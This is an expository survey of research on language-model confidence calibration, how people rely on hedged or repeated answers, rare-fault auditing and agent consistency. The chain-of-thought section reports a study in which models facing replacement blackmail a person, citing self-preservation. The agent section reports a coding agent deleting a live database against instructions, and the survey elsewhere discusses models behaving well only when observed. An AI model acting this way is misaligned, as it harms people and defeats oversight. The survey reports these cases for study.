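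So a model could match the best of these results by hedging every answer equally, and a user would learn nothing from the hedging about any particular answer. A rise from 0.57 to 0.75 could come from hedging the answers the model is unsure of or just from hedging more answers. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is a better guide, and it was poor with the simpler prompts. When Liu and colleagues compared average decisiveness with average confidence across question sets, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero for 14 of the 16 models.

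Their confidence estimates also have a weakness. They took the 20 comparison responses from a beam search, which looks for the most probable texts instead of sampling at random. Even when a model gives one answer 95% of the time, the list may include many alternatives that it would hardly ever give.

Weighting the bins equally also causes problems when a model's answers to the same question rarely disagree, because a few low-confidence answers can then determine much of the score. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) introduces a revised score that covers only the range of confidence a model uses. Its bins hold equal numbers of cases and are weighted by the range each one spans. The paper also applies the score to individual steps in a chain of thought, where a model can sound sure of an intermediate result that would often come out differently on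 another attempt.

### Faithful reports of shared errors

If a model repeats a common misconception in 95% of its samples and reports 95% confidence, that report is perfectly faithful to its samples even though the answer is wrong. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) therefore treats faithfulness and ordinary calibration as separate properties.

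Take 100 questions on which a model gives its top answer in 95% of the samples, and suppose that 60 of those answers are right. The model could state either of two percentages:

| Stated confidence | Faithfulness | Distance from accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | 35 points |
| 60% | 0.65 | 0 |

A model can satisfy both standards only if its sampled answers are calibrated, which is the first premise. If a post-trained model's answers aren't calibrated, its developer has to choose which standard it should meet. A user deciding whether to believe an answer would want to hear 60%, while someone studying how the model behaves might prefer 95%.

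A method meant to improve calibration can make a model's stated confidence less faithful to its own uncertainty. Liu and colleagues tested Fact-and-Reflection, a prompting method designed to make confidence match accuracy by having the model set out relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. On PopQA, it lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.21. Across question sets, a model's faithfulness was mostly weakly related to its calibration error.

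### One response that lists all the answers

A user can learn from a percentage or a hedge how sure a model is of one answer, but not which other answers it might have given. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) suggest that a response could summarise the whole answer distribution. For example, a model asked for the main city of France might reply that it is 75% sure the answer is Paris, but that the answer could also be Toulouse or Marseille.

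Their test of such a summary is whether it helps to predict the model's next response exactly as well as a large set of samples does. In terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, the ideal summary S satisfies

I(samples; next response) = I(S; next response).

They turn this into a score, SelfReflect, with a fill-in-the-blank task:

1. Sample 50 responses to the question.
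2. Sample a new response and hide one word of it.
3. Have a second language model predict the hidden word, once after reading the 50 responses and once after reading only the summary.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities.
5. Repeat for the other words, leaving out words like "the", and for 50 new responses, and average the distances.

Lower scores are better. If the hidden word is "Marseille", a judge that has read the 50 responses will give it some probability, and so will a judge that has read the summary above. A judge that has read only "It's Paris" will give it almost none, so the distance will be large.

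The score detects small omissions. In 94% of cases, it was higher for a complete summary than for one that left out some possibilities and details, compared with 48% when a language model rated the summaries directly. In 95% of cases, it was also higher for a summary with stated likelihoods than for the majority answer alone. The language model usually rated the majority answer higher, and chose the summary with likelihoods in only 25% of cases.

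The 2025 version reports that even leading reasoning models struggled to describe their own answer distributions without help. The abstract of a later version, *SelfReflect*, makes the stronger claim that modern models cannot reveal what they are uncertain about, whether through reasoning, chain of thought or fine-tuning for that purpose.

Models could write faithful summaries of their own responses once someone had sampled several and pasted them into the prompt. A single response can then convey the confidence measured by sampling, but this takes as much compute as sampling. The model is also summarising a list in its prompt, as it could do for a list from any other source.

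### Training on sample frequencies

A developer can do the sampling once, during training, and teach the model to state the result. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, do this in stages:

1. Sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions that have known answers, and group those that mean the same.
2. Work out how often answers with a given share of the samples are right, and convert each share into that rate.
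3. Translate the rate into one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".
4. Fine-tune the model to give its answer followed by the phrase.

If answers that appear in 90% of the samples are right only 70% of the time, the model learns to give them "high confidence" instead of "very high". The second step therefore makes the stated confidence somewhat less faithful to the spread of samples but a better guide to how often the answers are right.

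Given one right and one wrong answer, the stated phrase should put the right one higher. This is how often it did, where 50% is chance:

| Model and questions | Prompted for its confidence | Scored from 20 samples | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, exam questions | 59% | 67% | 69% |
| Llama 3B, exam questions | 55% | 65% | 74% |
| Ministral 8B, social situations | 54% | 60% | 63% |
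| Llama 3B, social situations | 55% | 60% | 78% |

After distillation, a single response indicated the model's uncertainty better than a method that draws 20 samples for every question. Without that training, the phrases a model used to express confidence could mislead. On questions about social situations, Llama was right 68% of the time in its lowest confidence group and 65% of the time in its highest.

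Without the conversion to accuracy rates, Llama's 78% on social situations fell to 68%. But distillation lowered the share of right answers in all four cases, by one to eight percentage points, compared with prompting the same models for their confidence. The largest drop was Llama's on exam questions, from 61% to 53%.

Cacioli tried something similar on Gemma 3 4B, the small model that gave nearly maximum confidence to almost everything. He published the plan and the criteria for success beforehand. The target for the model's stated confidence was 5% if none of ten sampled answers to a question was right, 95% if all ten were, and something in between otherwise.

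Under the plan, the model trained on only the 1,107 of 2,000 questions whose most common answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn false answers. This removed nearly all the low confidence targets. Most of the remaining targets were 95%, and the model learned to output that number regardless of the question. The rate at which it ranked a right answer above a wrong one fell from 55% to 51%, and the share of right answers fell from 57% to 50%. The experiment ended there under the rules set in advance.

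Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, which he reports as exploratory because it wasn't in the plan. The ranking figure rose to 77%. It was 50% in a control with the same targets shuffled among the questions, so the improvement didn't come from practising the format alone. But the model mostly gave one of two confidence levels. It gave 95% for about half of its answers, of which 77% were right, and 5% for nearly all the rest, of which 22% were right. The share of right answers still fell to about 50%. The result comes from one small model trained once, and the experiment needs repeating.

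His targets also count how many samples were correct, rather than how many matched the answer given. A false answer that appeared in all ten samples had a target of 5%, where a faithful report would be 100%. His figure of 99.9% for ranking answers directly from ten samples also depends on counting correct samples. That requires an answer key, so nobody could use the method on a question whose answer they don't already know.

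### Why an honest probability can earn the most

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target percentage for each question if the reward favours accurate percentages. The reward can use a proper scoring rule, which is a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability equals the true probability. Examples are the logarithmic penalty used in base-model training and the Brier penalty, (q − a)², where q is the stated probability and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

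If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p. At p = 0.7, the average loss is 0.21 for an answer of 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%.

Some penalties that look sensible don't encourage accurate confidence reports. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, the plain distance |q − a| gives it an average penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. A model trained on that penalty would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

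Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model reason, answer and then state a percentage. The reward is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, it works out like this:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
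| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A model that deliberately gives wrong answers with 0% confidence incurs no penalty but earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average if the model states that probability accurately, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state that probability.

The logarithmic penalty is proper, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than a real attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong one given with 0% confidence would earn 0. This can happen because the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the point for being right. Damani and his co-authors prove that a proper rule with a suitable limit on the penalty avoids this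 problem.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on questions that need facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages in two-thirds of cases. A version rewarded only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37. With the new reward, the error was 0.03 and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). Training on mathematics reduced the error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10.

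The gains only partly carried over to other subjects. On six sets of questions unlike the training data, the untrained model's error was 0.40. Rewarding correctness alone raised it to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21. An average gap of 21 points is still large for someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

### Why stated confidence stays high

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identifies a reason for some of the remaining error. Before any training on confidence, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B each stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they favoured the same few high values when they were wrong.

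Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces. If the model says "95%" in 99 responses out of 100, it will seldom be rewarded for saying "40%", even when "40%" would receive a higher reward. The less likely the model is to state a value, the weaker the training signal for that value. Training Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues reduced the calibration error, but stated confidence got no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

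Their remedy is to fine-tune the model beforehand to get it used to stating a wide range of values. They sample 50 responses to each question and set the target for each response halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. On a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, a right response has a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The targets average 60% over all the responses, which matches the success rate. The model then trains equally on every target value, and learns the reasoning only from right responses.

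This preparation reduced the calibration error after the same reinforcement learning from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 points on general questions. It also improved four other reinforcement-learning methods on both kinds of question.

### Training models to describe themselves

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this kind of training as one case of a wider programme. They propose rewarding agreement between a model's responses, including agreement between what it says about itself and what it does. They call this self-consistency, a term that also refers to a narrower voting procedure. Developers usually score each response separately, which misses some failures that appear only when responses are compared, such as a model changing a factual answer to suit the user's stated opinion.

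In the version for confidence, the model estimates its chance of success before it answers. The developer then samples many answers to the question and uses a proper scoring rule to compare this estimate with the actual success rate. If the estimate is 70% and 14 of 20 answers are right, the estimate is accurate. This still requires an answer key. Scoring the estimate against the share of samples that agree would remove that requirement and train faithfulness directly, but the model could then get the top score for reporting 95% when 95% of its samples give the same wrong answer.

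The case for the programme is that checking two responses against each other is often easier than specifying the right one, and language models can do much of the checking. A model that describes its own behaviour accurately would also be easier to audit, because an overseer could learn from one statement what would otherwise take many trials to discover.

Pres and colleagues discuss several objections to rewarding agreement. It may only move the difficulty into defining what counts as agreement. A model can also satisfy the definition in useless ways, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. This is especially easy for confidence, because a model that always claims to be certain can make the claim true of its samples by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. They suggest training for agreement together with ordinary objectives, or as a last stage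 that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. They accept that such training may make models too rigid for some tasks and that nobody has established when this happens.

Another objection concerns safety. A model trained to describe itself accurately in many settings may form a stable picture of what it is and how people train and test it, which could help it behave well only when observed. Proponents reply that consistent models are easier to oversee, and that a model trained to explain itself faithfully might report an intention to deceive. That reply depends on the training having worked on a deceptive model, where its failure would matter most. The objection has less force against training a model only to report its confidence, because stating a percentage after an answer seems to require much less of a self-image than describing motives.

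### The question, the answer or the chain of thought

Pres and colleagues have a model state its chance of success before it answers, so the figure applies to the question rather than to a particular answer. In the 70/20/10 example, if the distribution is calibrated, a random response has a 54% chance of being right (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). A model that described itself perfectly would therefore say 54% in all 100 responses, and a user who received C would see 54% beside an answer with a 10% chance of being right. The third premise requires the probability that the given answer is right, 70% for A and 10% for C, which the model can state only once it has the answer.

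Confidence can also be specific to one chain of thought. Two responses might both give A, one after checking the result by a second method and the other by guessing. Suppose that, over many questions where the top answer has a 70% share, half of the responses giving it include a check and are right 90% of the time, and the other half are right 50% of the time. Stating 90% for the checked responses and 50% for the others would be calibrated. It would also be more useful than stating 70% for all of them, with an average Brier penalty of 0.17 instead of 0.21. But the faithfulness measure would penalize this, scoring each response 0.8, because all responses with the same answer have the same sampling confidence.

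Training methods differ in how closely they tie stated confidence to the individual response. Hager and colleagues attach the same phrase to every response that gives the same answer to a question. Wang and colleagues use a halfway target that combines the question's success rate with whether the individual response was correct. Damani and colleagues reward each response separately, which allows confidence to depend on the chain of thought. In practice, their reward made stated confidence vary less between chains that reached the same answer and made high confidence in contradictory answers less common. Less variation is an improvement if the differences in confidence were noise, but a loss if some of them reflected better reasoning.

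When a model reports high confidence in contradictory answers, at most one of which can be right, this suggests that its confidence numbers mean little. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. If asked about each year separately, it might report 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and 60% confidence that he was born in 1990. They suspect that when a model has little information about a claim, including the claim in the prompt makes the model more likely to accept it.

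To correct for this, they have the model rate its confidence in several rival answers and, if the ratings add up to more than 100%, divide each by the total, so the two birth years would get 50% each. They then average each answer's resulting confidence with its share of the samples. With ten calls to the model, this average estimated the chance of being right better than the share alone did with 100 calls.

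Combining the two figures helps because they measure different things. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to give with the answer it was most likely to endorse as correct when asked. The two answers matched on only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions. On the other 408, a stated confidence that matched how often the model gave an answer could conflict with how likely the model was to endorse that answer.

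## Users and overseers who see one response

A developer with access to a model's logs can count how often the model gives each answer and estimate how many answers are wrong by checking some of them, but a user sees only one response and must decide what to do with it.

Even developers often know a model's error rate without knowing which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives an example in which a developer wants to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers. Because current confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones imperfectly, the developer would also have to withhold more than half of the right answers.

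### One question from a million users

Suppose a million people ask a model the same question in separate conversations. The model answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and its whole answer distribution is calibrated, so over many questions with this split A is right on 90% and B on 10%. The developer can give each user a random sample or give everyone the top answer:

| Policy | Wrong answers if A is right (90% chance) | Wrong answers if B is right (10% chance) | Expected wrong answers |
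|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample for each user | 100,000 | 900,000 | 180,000 |
| Top answer for everyone | 0 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

Each user is better off with the top answer, A, which is right 90% of the time, than with a random sample, which is right 82% of the time. Random sampling also does little to prevent widespread error. Giving everyone A has a 10% chance of misleading all million users, while random sampling has the same chance of misleading 900,000 and misleads 100,000 even when A is right.

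Random sampling makes the uncertainty easier to detect. Two users' answers differ 18% of the time, and in a group of ten there is a 65% chance that not everyone has the same answer. Under the other policy, all million users could compare answers and find no disagreement. They might take this as strong evidence, although it is one judgment repeated a million times.

The developer could get this information without misleading anyone by privately sampling the question 100 times. It could then give every user answer A and state that it has about a 90% chance of being right. Users would have both the better answer and a warning that it may be wrong. This works only if the model is calibrated, which few developers have shown for their deployed models.

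### How readers judge one answer

Without such a figure, readers have to judge from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can do this. In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly 50% to 63% of the time.

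Readers rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one 59% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

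The researchers then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers judged the model's answers more accurately in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who has another way to find the right one, and most of these readers knew too little about the subjects to do without the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

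The choice of hedge matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer introduced by various phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

Reliance differed by 28 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain", which mean much the same. Some of that difference could be chance, because all the figures are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. The larger difference, between 4% and 92%, is far too big to be chance. A model that attaches these phrases to the wrong answers could therefore do a lot of damage.

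### What readers do with several answers

An interface could also show several responses and let readers see any disagreement. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, tested this by asking 252 people one question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? Participants, who could not look the answer up, gave their own answer and then read one, two or three passages based on ChatGPT's responses. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

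Some participants started with a different answer from the one in the passages. When they saw only one passage, or all the passages agreed, 54 of 57 switched to the answer given. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer. Disagreement therefore made people more willing to stick with their own view. But they followed the majority about as often when it was wrong (11 of 16) as when it was right (27 of 38), so their extra scepticism did not help them pick out the wrong answers.

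Disagreement also lowered people's ratings of the AI's ability by 0.16 standard deviations and raised their scores on three comprehension questions by 0.13. The comprehension result should be read with caution because average scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed, and the gain appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct. The gain held for people who read two passages but was not significant for those who read three.

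*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) found a similar trade-off with many more decisions per person. In the main study, 260 people each made 50 predictions about other people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again. For each prediction, they made a first guess, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then decided. The AIs were simple statistical programs that were each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o, so their disagreements are more like those between different models than those between samples from one model.

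This is how people responded when their first guess differed from the majority of three AIs:

| Task | Switched when the advice was right: unanimous, split | Kept their answer when the advice was wrong: unanimous, split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90%, 46% | 21%, 60% |
| Reoffending | 54%, 31% | 42%, 75% |
| Dating | 59%, 37% | 32%, 65% |

When one AI disagreed with the others, people were less likely to follow bad advice but also more likely to reject good advice. Three AIs still helped more than one on two of the tasks. On incomes, for example, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five AIs helped no more than three, and when they split three to two, people's final decisions were not significantly better than their first guesses.

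Readers can also misinterpret the spread. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people a single GPT-4 response to a question and, separately, two sets of ten responses to the same question. They found no significant effect on trust, though a study this small could easily miss one. Some participants took agreement as a sign of reliability, but one thought the differing responses showed how much the model knew.

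One of their questions was a logic puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten responses the researchers reproduce begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family. A reader who chose the most common answer would be wrong, but one who followed the reasoning might notice that several of the eight go on to say that Keira's brother must be younger.

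Contradictions like these can alert a reader even within a single response. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 308 people and a fictional chatbot. People accepted its wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so the difference may be partly due to those three questions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), inconsistent explanations made people less confident but didn't make their answers more accurate.

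### How many samples it takes to find a rare fault

People who audit a model before release face a different problem, because the response that matters may be one that they never see. If a fault appears in 1% of samples, someone who reads one response has a 99% chance of missing it. The chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If a fault appears in 1% of samples, auditors have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 samples, and the chance passes 95% at 299. As a rule of thumb, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the fault's frequency, so a fault that occurs once in a million samples takes about three million. These figures assume that auditors recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, they need 598 samples for a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears in 1% of them.

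An auditor who reads 299 samples and finds no faults can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of responses are faulty. A million conversations could still include nearly 10,000 faulty responses.

The choice of prompts to sample also matters. A fault might appear in 1% of the responses to every prompt, or in every response to 1% of prompts. Sampling one prompt 299 times would probably reveal the first kind of fault, but has only a 1% chance of revealing the second. Finding the second kind takes many different prompts, though each needs to be tried only once.

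In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict faults too rare to appear in testing. They started from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This may be negligible for most queries, but a large deployment is more likely than testing to include a query for which it is high. Ten thousand queries with a one-in-a-million chance each together have only about a 1% chance of producing the behaviour at least once, which is lower than the chance from a single query with a 5% elicitation probability.

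Their method estimates how high the worst probability will be in a larger set of queries:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

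For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Making the query ten times rarer multiplied the exponent by two-thirds. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could then anticipate problems that did not appear in any test response.

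Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across their tests of the worst query, with sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% were that close. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

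The method has limits that matter to an auditor. Each forecast is based on only ten queries, so a different test set could give a different result. The method also assumes that queries in deployment resemble those in the test, but an attacker can keep changing tactics. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of a specific harmful text directly from the model's token probabilities, which let them measure tiny probabilities without drawing millions of samples. Outside auditors often lack access to those token probabilities.

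### Resampling a chain of thought

An auditor who finds a bad response will usually want to know why the model produced it. The chain of thought may not be enough to explain it, because it is also only one sample. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that auditors should resample the chain of thought before drawing conclusions.

Researchers studied a fictional scenario in which a model learns that it faces replacement and can blackmail the person responsible. They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Some contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader could easily take for the motive.

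To test this, they cut each chain just before a given sentence, had the model continue from there 100 times, and compared how often the continuations ended in blackmail or in a milder response. Because a model may express the same idea a few lines later, they also repeated the procedure until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the text.

Removing the statements about self-preservation made almost no difference to what the models did. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing the person about his affair, had a larger effect. This is good evidence that the statements did little to cause the blackmail, but weaker evidence about motives, since something can influence a model without appearing in its chain of thought.

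Another of their experiments shows such an influence. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and picked 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then repeated each question without the hint, added the first sentence of its chain, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The share that reached the hinted answer generally rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, was 30% less common in the hinted chains, but someone who read only one chain could not notice this.

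Resampling can also show how arbitrary an individual decision was. Macar and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to decide whether to interview job applicants, and picked eight prompts on which its answers varied. On average, 46% of its answers were yes. A rejected applicant would see a reasoned refusal, even though another run on the same application might well have produced an invitation.

### Agents that cannot start again

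An agent is a model that takes actions, such as editing files or sending emails, often over many steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measuring how consistently an agent behaves when it repeats a task under the same conditions. If it succeeds on a task with frequency p, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

An agent's consistency on a task equals one if it always succeeds or always fails, and zero if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always completes the same 70% of its tasks and never completes the rest, while another has a 70% chance of success on every task. Both have an accuracy of 70%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.16. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but has to check every run of the second. If the second agent performs the same task daily for a week,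 there is only an 8% chance that all seven runs succeed.

Two other measures compare how often an agent takes each type of action, and in what order, from run to run. Another measures variation in time and cost. An agent's actions, time and cost can vary even when the outcome doesn't, which makes the agent harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, using these and other measures, including how well agents handle faults and rephrased instructions. They found that over two years of releases, accuracy had improved greatly but reliability only slightly.

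Measuring consistency requires running a task repeatedly from the same starting point, which is often impossible once an agent is at work. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Running it again afterwards would test it with the database already gone. An agent also can't unsend an email, and the recipient's reply carries into every later step.

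Early choices make the problem worse. If an agent planning a trip books a flight for the wrong day, every later booking may match that date, so the rest of the run will look competent. Repeating only the later steps would reproduce the mistake, because the agent would still be working from a record with the wrong date.

Developers can run agents many times on copies of a system, though a copy can't reproduce how real people would respond. In deployment, an overseer can sample several proposed actions before the agent carries out any of them. If nine proposals would archive some old files and the tenth would delete them, the overseer learns that deletion is unusual before any files are lost, although this doesn't show that archiving is right.

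### When another sample is worth its cost

Another sample is worth paying for only if it could change what someone does. Suppose acting on a right answer gains G, acting on a wrong one loses L, and doing nothing gains and loses nothing. Someone who gives the answer a probability p of being right should act if

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L).

The value of another sample is the expected gain from deciding after seeing it, minus the expected gain from deciding now. The sample is worth drawing if that value outweighs the time and compute needed to draw it.

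Take the calibrated model with easy and hard questions, where a single answer has a 60% chance of being right, which rises to 87% if a second sample agrees and falls to 20% if it disagrees. Let a right answer be worth $10. The last column shows the value of a perfect outside check that reveals whether the answer is right:

| Loss from a wrong answer | Confidence needed to act | Value of a second sample | Value of a perfect check |
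|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 9% | $0 | $0.40 |
| $10 | 50% | $2.40 | $4.00 |
| $15 | 60% | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| $50 | 83% | $1.20 | $6.00 |
| $100 | 91% | $0 | $6.00 |

When a mistake costs $1, the user should act even if the second sample disagrees, so drawing it is pointless. When a mistake costs $100, acting is too risky even if the second sample agrees, so one more sample is again worth nothing. Two more samples would be worth $3.44, because if all three agree, the answer has a 97% chance of being right.

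For this invented model, enough agreeing samples would justify almost any decision. Real models repeat some of their mistakes in nearly every sample, which limits how strongly agreement can support an answer. On one set of science questions in Ding's audit, nearly half of GPT-4.1's answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong. At that rate, acting on such an answer makes sense only when a mistake would do little more harm than a right answer would do good, however many further samples agree. Checking a reliable outside source avoids this limit because the source doesn't share the model's mistakes.

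Sampling several answers takes extra computation. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) note that the number of comparisons needed to group the answers grows with the square of the number of samples, so ten samples can require 45 comparisons by a second model. They found that a model fine-tuned on about 1,000 graded answers estimated its chance of being right better than the standard methods they tested, with little extra computation per question.

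Kim and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence on outside checks. Their participants answered difficult questions with the chatbot's help, and the researchers varied whether it gave an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. These are the shares of participants' final answers that were right:

| What came with the chatbot's answer | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
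| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources without explanations helped in both cases, but the study used mostly accurate and relevant sources, which real chatbots don't always provide.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people got only 37% of answers right when they clicked on a source, compared with 24% when they didn't. Those who chose to click may have been more careful anyway, and they spent roughly two minutes on each question instead of one.

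Displaying a model's uncertainty can make people check its answers less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw the uncertainty for the whole answer, for each step of the argument or for each word. People who saw it for each step clicked on links less than the first group (32%, compared with 56%) and searched the web less (25%, compared with 34%). People who saw it for each word agreed with the chatbot more often (73%, compared with 67%).

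None of the displays made people's answers significantly more accurate. The figures came from GPT-4o mini's own statements and token probabilities, and the researchers suspect that overconfidence made them less useful. The displays were probably less reliable than an outside check, so they shouldn't replace one.

Users can also doubt a response too much. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who thought a question was hard for a chatbot were more likely to reject its correct answer and get the question wrong. They did better when another AI source confirmed the answer.
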